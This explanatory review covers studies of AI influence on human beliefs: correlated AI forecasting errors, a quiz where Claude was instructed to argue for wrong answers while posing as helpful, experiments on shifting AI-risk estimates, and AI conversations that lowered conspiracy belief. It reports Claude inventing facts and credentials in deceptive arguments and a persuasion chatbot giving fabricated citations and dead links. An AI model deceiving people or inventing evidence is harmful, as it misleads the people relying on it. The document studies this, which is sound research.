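Consulting several different AI systems may not restore much of the lost variety. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on people typically found 0.1 to 0.3. If *k* forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation ρ, the mean squared error of their average forecast is ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k* times that of a single forecaster. Averaging three forecasters therefore reduces the error by about 53% when the correlation is 0.2, but only 15% when it is 0.77. Part of the correlation comes from the events themselves, since two people who independently answer 50% to every question will have perfectly correlated errors.

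Spiro also looked for signs that AI had already influenced the Metaculus crowd, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Beyond the crowd's general movement toward the truth, its forecasts moved about 2% of the way to the models' forecasts (95% interval −3% to 7%). The spread of the crowd's forecasts across questions didn't narrow either. But these results are very weak evidence about forecasters today, because the later forecasts dated from around February 2023, when few forecasters can have been relying on chatbots and none could have used the models in the study.

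### A more accurate adviser

GPT-4 Turbo is now outdated, and its successors deserve more weight. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, found that models of its generation did about as well as the median forecast of ordinary people and clearly worse than superforecasters. By late 2026 the best AI systems were about as good as the best human forecasters. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a statistical tie between ten professionals and the ten best bots. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general-purpose chatbots about six months behind the specialized systems and warns that both AI and human forecasters keep underestimating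 progress in AI.

On standard forecasting questions, most people would now be more accurate if they moved most of the way toward a good system's probability. A newer trial suggests that they often don't get the full benefit. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming 2026), 78 adults in teams of three gave probabilities for real events on the prediction market Polymarket. Some teams worked without AI and others had one of four AI models. On a Brier score multiplied by 100, where lower is better and always saying 50% earns 25, people without AI scored 14.7 and the models on their own averaged 5.5. People with AI averaged about 13.6, barely better than those without it.

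That average hides very different results. Ming sorted the people with AI by how they had worked:

| How people used the AI | People | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly adopted its answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used it to check a guess they already had | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 3.8 |

The people who used the AI to check their own guesses did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Those who reasoned with it came close to the market's score of 3.5. But this was a small pilot, and nobody assigned participants a way of using the AI. The nine who reasoned with it also scored much higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so they might have forecast well however they had used it.

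## A paid quiz in which AI argued for right and wrong answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) told an AI to argue sometimes for the right answer and sometimes for the wrong one. They compared it with people who could earn money by persuading. The flawed assistant in the forecasting study gave poor forecasts, but it wasn't assigned a particular wrong answer to argue for.

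On February 10, 2025, they ran an online quiz with 1,242 people in the United States. Of these, 354 acted as persuaders and 888 took the quiz: 180 alone, 354 while chatting with a human persuader, and 354 while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in 2024. Each person got ten questions with two possible answers, drawn from three sets:

- trivia, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia
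- "illusion" questions, which pair the right answer with an invented one, such as whether Edvard Munch painted *The Scream* or *The Ballet of the Swan*
- forecasts, such as whether the S&P 500 would be higher in two weeks

For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the correct answer (truthful persuasion) or the incorrect one (deceptive persuasion), so almost every quiz taker encountered both kinds of persuasion. Persuaders knew the right answers, except on the forecasts, where they saw only the trend over the previous two weeks. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful. They had two to three minutes to chat and answer each question, and they rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Everyone earned £5, and the most persuasive humans and most accurate quiz takers got a £10 bonus.

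The researchers told Claude that its partner had agreed to a game in which lying was allowed, and told it to always pretend to be helping. In a chat about the name of Darwin's ship, Claude wrote that Darwin had sailed on HMS Endeavour, and claimed to have studied this in a history of science class. A human persuader with the same task said the ship was named the Terrier, after the boat builder's favorite breed of dog.

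### How many answers the persuaders changed

When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human argued for it. The table splits these rates by whether the argument was for the right or wrong answer. It also gives the share of correct answers, which was 70.2% among people who took the quiz alone.

| Persuader | Followed the persuader | Answered correctly | Change from solo group |
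|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, truthful | 88.6% | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Human, truthful | 85.1% | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude, deceptive | 45.7% | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| Human, deceptive | 35.4% | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

The following rates include many people who would have given the same answer anyway, so they don't measure how much the persuaders shifted answers. If 70% of people know the capital of Australia, a persuader who argues for the right answer will seem to succeed 70% of the time even if nobody reads the messages, and one who argues for the wrong answer will seem to succeed 30% of the time. The last column of the table corrects for this by comparing accuracy with that of people who took the quiz alone.

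Subtracting solo accuracy from the rates at which people followed their persuader would be misleading, because the two measures scored forecasts differently. Liu and colleagues counted a forecast as following a truthful persuader if it matched the recent trend, but as correct only if it matched what later happened. The trend pointed the wrong way on 4 of the 18 forecasting questions. The subtraction would give shifts of 18.4 points for Claude's truthful arguments and 15.9 for its deceptive ones, which reverses their order in the table.

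The overall following rate has a simpler baseline of 50%. Chance decided which side the persuader took, so a person who ignored the persuader would still end up on its side half the time, however much they knew. People followed Claude 67.5% of the time and the human persuaders 59.9% of the time. Claude therefore moved about 17.5% of answers to its side on balance, and the humans about 9.9%. By this measure Claude had almost 1.8 times as much influence as the humans, although the raw rates look much closer.

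The humans were fairly weak competition, though. They were ordinary participants with no known skill at persuading, only 50 of the 354 could win the bonus, and they wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used much stronger human rivals.

### Whether true or false arguments moved people more

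Claude's deceptive arguments moved people by 15.1 points and its truthful ones by 12.2. Each figure has a standard error of 2 points or more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The human persuaders' deceptive and truthful arguments moved people by the same amount.

People answering alone were already right 70.2% of the time, so truthful persuaders could also raise accuracy by only 29.8 percentage points at most, while deceptive persuaders could lower it by up to 70.2. Odds allow a fairer comparison. Claude's truthful arguments multiplied the group's odds of a correct answer by about 2.0, and its deceptive arguments divided them by about 1.9, so the two were about equally strong on this scale.

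The results also depend on the choice of questions. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 12 questions that more than 90% of the solo group had answered correctly. In that analysis, Claude raised accuracy by 15.3 points when truthful and lowered it by 10.9 when deceptive, so truthful persuasion had the larger effect.

The drop from 15.1 to 10.9 implies that deception worked unusually well on those 12 easy questions. Comparing how often people followed Claude with and without those questions suggests that around 30% of answers to them were the wrong option Claude argued for, although fewer than 10% of people got them wrong alone. Many of the people who followed Claude may have known the right answer only vaguely, and they had little at stake in a trivia quiz.

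The solo group is also an imperfect control. Its members could move on from a question after 20 seconds, while everyone with a persuader had to spend at least two minutes on each one. If the extra time alone made people more accurate, the true effect of truthful persuasion is smaller than 12.2 points and that of deceptive persuasion is larger than 15.1. A control group that chatted about something else for two minutes would have shown whether it did.

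### Facts and forecasts

On the trivia and illusion questions only, people working alone got roughly 80% right. Claude raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by about 19 when it argued for a wrong one. The human persuaders raised it by about 8 and lowered it by about 9.

Liu and colleagues do not give these figures for forecasts alone, but forecasts made up about a third of the quiz, so the figures can be estimated by comparing the results with and without them. People followed Claude on roughly 78% of forecasts when it argued for the trend and 57% when it argued against it. The average, about 67%, is almost the same as for the factual questions, so Claude seems to have influenced forecasts about as much as factual answers.

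Accuracy on forecasts changed less, by roughly 9 points up and 6 points down. Claude didn't know the outcomes, so even its "truthful" arguments sometimes led people to the wrong answer. The solo group got about half of the forecasts right, no better than chance.

With contested questions, as with the quiz's forecasts but not its trivia, the persuader can't look up the answer. But few people have strong feelings about forecasts such as the temperature in New York in two weeks, as they might about a contested question.

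### Confidence and earnings

The confidence ratings are the closest this study comes to probability judgments. Someone who answers "False" with 79% confidence is in effect giving the statement a 21% chance of being true. With ratings split by direction, one could calculate how far the persuaders moved these probabilities, but Liu and colleagues report only overall averages:

| Group | Average confidence | Answers that were correct |
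|---|---|---|
| Solo | 66.5% | 70.2% |
| Human persuader | 75.3% | about 70% |
| Claude | 78.9% | about 69% |

People who worked alone were slightly less confident than their accuracy warranted. People who talked with Claude were 12 points more confident than those who worked alone but no more accurate, because its truthful arguments raised accuracy about as much as its deceptive ones lowered it. Some of the extra confidence may have come from spending longer on each question, or from having a partner who agreed with them. The bonus depended only on correct answers, so nobody had a financial reason to report their confidence carefully.

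In the first version of *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) wrote that Claude's truthful arguments raised quiz takers' earnings and its deceptive ones lowered them. They inferred this from the quiz takers' accuracy. They paid a fixed number of bonuses, including 50 to the most accurate people among all those who had a persuader, so persuasion could change who won a bonus but not how much this group earned in total.

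If each correct answer paid £1, a person answering ten questions would earn about £7.00 alone, £8.20 with a Claude that always argued for the right answer, and £5.50 with one that always argued for a wrong answer. The £5.50 figure is probably too low, because people became harder to deceive as the quiz went on.

### Fading over ten questions

On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders. This lead shrank by about 1 point with each question, to around 4 points on the tenth. Claude's influence fell from roughly 23 points above the 50% baseline to 14 in about half an hour. The human persuaders did no worse at the end than at the beginning.

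Most of the decline came from deceptive persuasion. The rate at which people followed Claude fell by 1.6 points per question when it argued for the wrong answer, and by a statistically insignificant 0.45 points when it argued for the right one. People seem to have noticed when Claude defended something they knew to be false, and trusted it less afterward. Liu and colleagues looked at cases in which someone stayed at least 80% confident in the correct answer while Claude argued against it. People followed Claude 72.6% of the time before such a case and 60.5% of the time after it. With human persuaders, the rates were 60.0% and 59.1%.

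A similar gap didn't appear with the human persuaders. It should have if the gap arose without any learning, just because people who hold firm once are harder to persuade in general.

People may also have tired of Claude's style. An AI model counted an average of 5.3 kinds of repeated phrasings and rhetorical habits per conversation for Claude and 3.1 for humans. Suspicion alone that the partner was an AI probably doesn't explain the decline. About half of the people with a human partner thought they were talking to an AI, and they followed their partner about as often as the rest of that group did, with no significant decline.

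In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who saw one-line advice needed feedback to learn to discount a bad adviser. The quiz takers got no answers until the end, but they already knew enough of them to catch Claude making false claims. On a subject where people can't recognize false claims, they would have less chance to learn to discount a bad adviser, and its influence might fade more slowly. The quiz study had no later follow-up, so it can't show how long any changed beliefs lasted.

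### The follow-up with DeepSeek

Liu and colleagues then tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, on 374 new quiz takers, while another 185 took the quiz alone. They replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and about conspiracy claims, half of them true. This study had no new human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first study on the trivia and illusion questions that both groups had answered.

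DeepSeek's advantage over the human persuaders was smaller than Claude's. On the shared questions, quiz takers followed DeepSeek 62.6% of the time and the human persuaders 59.3% of the time, a difference that could be chance (p = .073). DeepSeek was clearly ahead only when arguing for wrong answers, when quiz takers followed it 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for the humans. Its lead started at about 7 points and was gone by the tenth question.

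But DeepSeek's deceptive arguments moved people about twice as far as its truthful ones. Across all the questions, accuracy was 75.3% in the solo group, 83.6% with truthful arguments and 57.8% with deceptive ones, a gain of 8.3 points and a loss of 17.5. Accuracy was already high without AI, which left less room for improvement, but this explains only part of the difference. Truthful arguments raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.7, while deceptive ones lowered them by a factor of 2.2. Together, the two studies give no sign that false arguments are generally less persuasive than true ones when people can't check them, and some sign that they can be more persuasive.

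### Whether conviction explains the advantage

Liu and colleagues suggest that the AI systems persuaded people partly by sounding more certain. They counted "maximizers", words such as "absolutely" and "totally", in the persuaders' messages. Claude used more of them than humans did, and persuaders who used more had higher following rates. In a statistical model, Claude's heavier use of maximizers accounted for about 1.5 of the 7.6 points by which it beat the humans.

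That is only a fifth of the gap, and Claude used just 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words, or about one extra per ten-question quiz. One extra word is very unlikely to have had that much effect by itself, so maximizers may be a sign of a more assured style. The count is a crude measure of that style because the word list leaves out "definitely", which Claude used repeatedly in the published sample chats.

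Other results fit the explanation poorly. Humans used hedges such as "maybe" and "probably" about 40% more often than the AI systems, but hedging did not predict lower following rates. DeepSeek used even more maximizers than Claude and persuaded fewer people. It is also unclear whether the wording caused the agreement, because a persuader is more likely to write "absolutely" to someone who already agrees. The researchers did not preregister this analysis or vary the wording at random.

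*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* reports an experiment that randomly varied the tone of the AI's answers. Neutral answers changed people's beliefs the most, and hedged answers changed them the least. Avoiding hedges may therefore help a persuader more than sounding very confident does.

Claude's longer messages could also explain the gap. In the same kind of model, length accounted for 6.5 of the 7.6 points, but the uncertainty ranged from zero to more than the whole gap, and the effect was no longer significant once the model included the other features of the text. Length is also hard to separate from content, because a 70-word message has room for a reason, a supporting detail and a reply to an objection, while a 14-word message usually doesn't. Researchers could test whether conviction matters by giving people the same arguments at the same length and randomly varying only how certain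 they sound.

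## Moving estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe

No one can quickly check an estimate of the chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2100. In the paid quiz, researchers could check the trivia answers at once and the forecasts within two weeks. Informed people's estimates of the catastrophe risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and few studies have measured what changes them. Only one of the four cases below involved an AI persuader, a chatbot on a public website. In the other three, people or written texts made the arguments.

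### Two months of argument between two camps

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, paid 22 people to debate whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that would keep the population or the world economy tiny for a million years. Eleven were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The other eleven were "concerned" specialists, such as AI safety researchers, whom the organizers expected to put the chance above 10%.

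Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe an unusually thorough exchange. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. They debated on an online forum and held one-on-one video calls every two weeks, in which they had to summarize each other's views. By the end, both camps could state the other side's best arguments well, but their forecasts had barely changed:

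| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but the concerned group's odds were still about 210 times the skeptics' at the end, down from about 330 times at the start. The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved toward the concerned group.

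The arguments may not have caused much of this movement. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The project had no comparison group that followed the news without debating.

The earlier tournament had a similar result. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either side's estimates. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when a question concerns a future too distant for anyone to prove them wrong. In support, they note that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next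 few years. People who think AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable would also be expected to make such forecasts.

The question's time limit also matters. Both camps gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The median probability of a broader set of severe harms from AI within the next thousand years was 30% among skeptics and 40% in the concerned group. A skeptic could therefore accept much of the case for worry and still barely change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

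### Judging a shift when nobody knows the answer

Even without an outcome to score, researchers can check whether a person's probabilities are consistent. A coherent person's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a reassuring event that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. To be consistent, that person must raise their estimate to 29.7% if the event doesn't happen, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

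Under this rule, someone who starts at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever going above 1%, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% probability already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The skeptics' small updates were therefore about what they should have predicted, and are not in themselves a sign of stubbornness. If a chatbot moved half of such a group above 1%, their first answers may have been careless, the chatbot may have had evidence they thought very unlikely to exist, or it may have moved them further than its arguments justified.

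Near-term events provide a partial check on the accuracy of these forecasts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), superforecasters in the earlier tournament had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. That is some evidence that the experts better understood how fast AI was advancing, but much weaker evidence about whether AI will kill everyone. The participants in the 2023 project looked for questions that would settle more of their disagreement by 2030. One of the best was whether evaluators would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By the participants' own forecasts, even the answer to that question would resolve only about 5% of their disagreement.

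A single probability may also be the wrong thing to ask for. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe.) One side of the die definitely has a star, and three others might. A person could reasonably answer 1/6 if asked how confident to be in rolling a star, and 4/6 if asked whether a star could come up. An argument that reveals a new way for AI to cause disaster might raise the higher figure without changing the lower one. Someone who has to give one number must choose which of the two to report, and switching between them would look like a change of belief.

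### Small probabilities and answer formats

How researchers ask for a small probability can change the answer far more than any argument in these studies did. The organizers of the earlier tournament asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, they asked for the same chance in the form "1 in X", after showing ten examples such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median was then 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

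Neither figure clearly shows what the public believes. The examples included some very rare events, which probably lowered people's answers, while people who answer in percentages rarely think of numbers far below 1%. Experienced forecasters are probably less sensitive to the format. But if ordinary participants go from 2% to 4% after a conversation, it is hard to know what they believed before it.

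A poll by AI Impacts, a research group that surveys opinion on AI, shows how the format affects measured changes. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 500 people gave their probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered", read one of eleven short texts, and answered again. The average was 24% and the median 11% before reading. Afterward, 20% of people gave a higher number, 15% a lower one and 65% the same one, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

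People answered by typing a number, moving a slider or clicking a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those with the slider changed their answers much more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. A study with sliders will therefore seem to show more people changing their minds, even if the text has no effect. Those with buttons gave lower probabilities from the start, perhaps because the options "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal.

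One of the eleven texts was a control, which argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked ninth at raising people's probabilities but third on how "compelling" people found it, so the "compelling" ratings are a poor guide to persuasion. The ranking of the arguments isn't reliable either, since each had only about 45 readers if the groups were the same size.

An argument for AI risk can also lower people's estimates. The text about expert opinion was the worst at raising them. A reader of AI Impacts' blog pointed out that this text mentions a 5% risk. Someone who starts at 24% and moves 40% of the way to 5% would end up at about 16%. In a small early round, the texts also listed counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their probability while 7 raised it. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments in later rounds, the average went up. To interpret a shift,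 researchers need to know what number an argument implies and whether the person started above or below it.

### A public event at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous surveys from before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

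Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change. People chose among seven ranges, and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so a few people in the middle going from 59% to 61% could have moved the median from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean rose by only 6 points, and 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times.

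The change depended strongly on how much people said they already knew about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved most, plausibly because more of the arguments were new to them. This may help explain why the forecasters who debated for weeks moved so little. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so people whose minds had just changed may have underestimated how much they knew before. The fall among experts is based on two people.

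The audience was also far from typical. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and their starting median estimate was 50%. A 2023 survey of AI researchers found a median of 5% on a similar question that did not assume companies go unimpeded. The results therefore give little idea of how such a talk would affect skeptics.

There was no control group, and attendees who had just heard a speaker warn of extinction may have felt pressure to give a higher number. If their answers varied widely, this demand effect could be as large as about 4 points, most of the average change. Forty people who took the first survey also skipped the second, and some may have done so because they disliked the talk.

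### A chatbot that argues for the risk

*We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (MikhailSamin, 2025) announced a chatbot that answers objections to the claim that AI is likely to kill everyone. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) The site asks users to rate how helpful a reply was, from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". The first 24 ratings had a median of 5 out of 10 and an average of 4.46.

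The site did not collect probabilities before and after the conversation, so these ratings can't show how far anyone's probability moved. One person gave a zero because they already agreed. The developer worried most that people who leave ratings may differ from other users. The average also fell after the announcement appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already knew the arguments.

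Forum user titotal reported that the chatbot had cited a paper for a 69% figure and a quotation that the paper doesn't contain, and had given dead links. titotal called it a "lying propaganda bot". MikhailSamin agreed that the chatbot invents links and survey details, but replied that a notice on the page warns of this, that such questions are rare, and that the chatbot doesn't invent facts to favor its side. In the same conversation with titotal, the chatbot had said that surveys don't show an overwhelming majority of researchers giving extinction even a moderate probability.

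That is a fair defense against the charge of deliberate deception, but not of inaccuracy. A precise percentage with a link looks like strong evidence, and readers can't tell from a general warning which numbers are false. A chatbot could also mislead people by presenting only one side, even if it got every fact right.

Another user, Ian Turner, asked whether the same method could persuade people of false beliefs, such as exaggerated dangers of vaccines. The developer replied that the method depends on being right, because the conversations are mostly about valid arguments. But the developer also said that the instructions were private because someone could change them to argue for anything. If so, the chatbot's success at persuading people is weak evidence that its conclusion is true. In the paid quiz, Claude was about as persuasive when arguing for wrong answers as for right ones.

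### The trial that is missing

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot about this probability, or about a similar one decades ahead, and measured the effect. Such a trial would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could recruit people with a wide range of starting estimates, including many below 1%, and randomly assign them to one of four groups:

- an AI that argues the risk is higher than the person thinks
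- an AI that argues the risk is lower
- an AI that presents the best case on both sides
- an AI that chats about a neutral, non-political topic, the control used in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026)

If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, researchers need about 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two groups. They should randomly vary whether people answer in percentages or as "1 in X", and analyze changes in log-odds as well as in percentage points. The AI should give no probabilities in half of the conversations, so that researchers can separate the effect of its reasons from the effect of seeing a number.

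Having an AI argue for a higher estimate with one group and a lower estimate with another gives some information about accuracy, even though nobody knows the answer. Suppose the "higher" group ends at an average of 30% and the "lower" group at 10%. Because these averages are 20 points apart, their average distance from whatever probability a well-informed person would reach after hearing both cases must be at least 10 points. Each person could then have a second conversation with an AI that argues the opposite side. If people who heard the same two cases in a different order still end up far apart, the order, as well as the arguments, is affecting their beliefs.

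*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. Telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much less persuasive when it argued for the conspiracy. A trial on AI risk could test the same instruction on an AI arguing for higher estimates and on one arguing for lower estimates. If the instruction made one side much less persuasive than it made the other, that side had depended more on false claims.

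Researchers should ask participants for their estimates again after a month or more, and include questions whose answers will be known within a year or two, such as what evaluators will find in the next generation of models. If the conversations made people's short-range forecasts less accurate, that would be a reason to distrust the shift in their long-range forecasts.

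## Conversations that lowered belief in conspiracy theories

Researchers have repeatedly run randomized trials in which an AI argues against a conspiracy theory that the participant already believes, though no trial of this kind exists for AI risk. One of the conspiracy trials checked the result two months later. Conspiracy beliefs are a harder test than trivia or stock-market forecasts, because many people hold them firmly and some consider them central to how they see the world.

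Many psychologists thought that facts could do little to change belief in conspiracy theories because people hold these beliefs to satisfy emotional or social needs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand suspected a simpler explanation, that people can believe the same theory for different reasons, which a standard rebuttal may not address. A language model can respond to whatever evidence a person brings up.

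### The 2024 experiments

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested this idea in two experiments, which they published in the journal *Science* as *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The AI was GPT-4 Turbo, and each participant went through the same steps:

1. They described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them.
2. The AI condensed this into a single statement.
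3. They rated their confidence in the statement from 0 to 100.
4. They had a three-round conversation with the AI. By random assignment, it either tried to persuade them that the theory was false or, in the control group, discussed a neutral topic.
5. They rated the same statement again.

Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) reprints one of the conversations. A participant believed that aliens had appeared at a Miami mall because so many police responded to what the media called a fight among juveniles, and because a video seemed to show an alien. The AI replied that police often send many officers when they don't know how serious a situation is, and that videos can be misleading. When the participant asked why the place had been so brightly lit and why nobody was arrested, the AI offered ordinary explanations for both. The participant's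 confidence in the theory fell from 78 to 12.

Conversations with AI that averaged 8.4 minutes lowered participants' confidence in their conspiracy theories by about 20%, according to MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024). That is a relative figure, so a person who starts at 80 would drop 16 points, to 64. About one in four participants rejected their theory afterward, ending below 50. Someone who goes from 80 to below 50 drops more than 30 points, so this quarter may account for around half of the average change, with most other participants moving much less.

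If we read the ratings as probabilities, a drop from 80% to 64% cuts the odds that the theory is true from 4:1 to about 1.8:1. A person who makes this change treats the AI's arguments as a little more than twice as likely to be available if the theory is false as if it is true. The evidence against a theory such as a faked moon landing is far stronger than that, so the average participant, who still thought the theory was more likely true than false, moved too little.

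Belief also fell in conspiracy theories that the conversation did not cover. In the first experiment, participants had rated 15 well-known theories before describing their own. This spillover suggests that people did more than concede a few details about one event. But the same drop would occur if participants had worked out that the researchers disapproved of conspiracy theories and answered accordingly.

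### Follow-ups at ten days and two months

Costello and his co-authors followed up with participants in the first experiment after ten days and two months. The effect was still there both times, and MIT Sloan describes it as undiminished at two months.

A drop in belief that lasts for weeks is hard to explain as politeness toward the researchers, since the wish to please should weaken over that time. A wish to appear consistent is harder to rule out, because a person who told a chatbot that it was right may remember changing their mind and give a similar rating later.

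The result also covers only the people who answered the follow-ups. Nearly equal shares of both groups answered the first one, so dropouts probably did not create the difference between the groups, but the effect may have faded faster among people who dropped out. Most of these theories concern past events, on which little new evidence appears, so a change of mind may last longer than it would on a political question, where both sides keep campaigning.

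### The correction

In 2026, *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem while a journal looks into it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two faults: the researchers had not applied the rules for excluding participants as the paper described, and an error in merging files had added spurious rows to the public dataset. Costello and his co-authors reported the faults to the journal themselves after learning that some of the published values were hard to reproduce.

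Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The corrected samples contain 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The total of 2,094 is about 4% smaller than the 2,190 in the original paper. The estimate hardly changed. They still report that belief fell by about 20% and that the drop was present two months after the conversations.

Rounding could hide a change of about a point, but not one large enough to affect the conclusion. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

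### Whether the rated statement inflates the effect

Even if the analysis is correct, a person's rating of a summary can fall without any change in their belief in its main claim. The AI's summary of the Miami theory claimed that aliens had been at the mall, and also mentioned the police response, the media's account and the video evidence. Suppose a person is 90% sure that aliens were there and, if they were, 85% sure that the video shows one. They should then give both claims together a probability of 0.90 × 0.85, or about 77%. If the AI convinces them that the video is probably fake, the second figure might fall to 15% and the rating to about 14%, even though they are still 90% sure about the aliens.

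The actual participant wrote at the end that the incident was perhaps just an overblown altercation, so belief in the aliens had fallen as well. But a lower rating alone doesn't show whether someone doubts the conspiracy or only the evidence they cited for it. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues kept the conversation the same but had the AI leave the person's own evidence out of the statement that 164 participants rated. If doubts about the evidence alone had inflated the original result, confidence in this more general statement should have fallen less. It fell by 13.3 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. The 95% interval for the difference is consistent with the more general statement reducing the effect by at most 1.6 points, or about 15%.

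The timing of the first rating might also explain some of the drop. In the standard procedure, people list their evidence just before they rate their belief. Rehearsing the case for a theory might raise the first rating temporarily, so that it would later fall even without the AI. It could also make people notice gaps in what they know. In another version, 137 participants rated their belief before they listed their evidence. Their belief started at 82.5, close to the 80.5 in the standard version, and fell by 10.3 points. Question order therefore seems to matter little, although the interval is wide enough that order could account for almost half of the effect.

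### Warnings, debates and single messages

The same experiment varied the conversation and how the researchers presented it. The differences in the table are adjusted for people's starting belief, so subtracting one drop in belief from another won't give exactly the same numbers.

| Version | People | Drop in points | Difference from standard (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | 333 | 10.9 | |
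| Belief rated before evidence | 137 | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
| More general statement | 164 | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
| Participants told the AI would try to persuade them | 132 | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 131 | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| AI told to keep replies short | 137 | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
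| AI told to use no facts or arguments | 129 | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |

Only the last version clearly differs from the standard one. When people were told the AI's aim, an estimated five-sixths of the effect remained, so the effect did not depend on hiding that aim. However, the groups were too small to detect modest differences reliably. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a difference had to be at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the effect itself. For each version except the one without facts, Costello and colleagues estimated a probability of at least 97% that half or more of the effect remained. That is reassuring about each objection separately, but they did not test several changes at once, and small reductions could add up.

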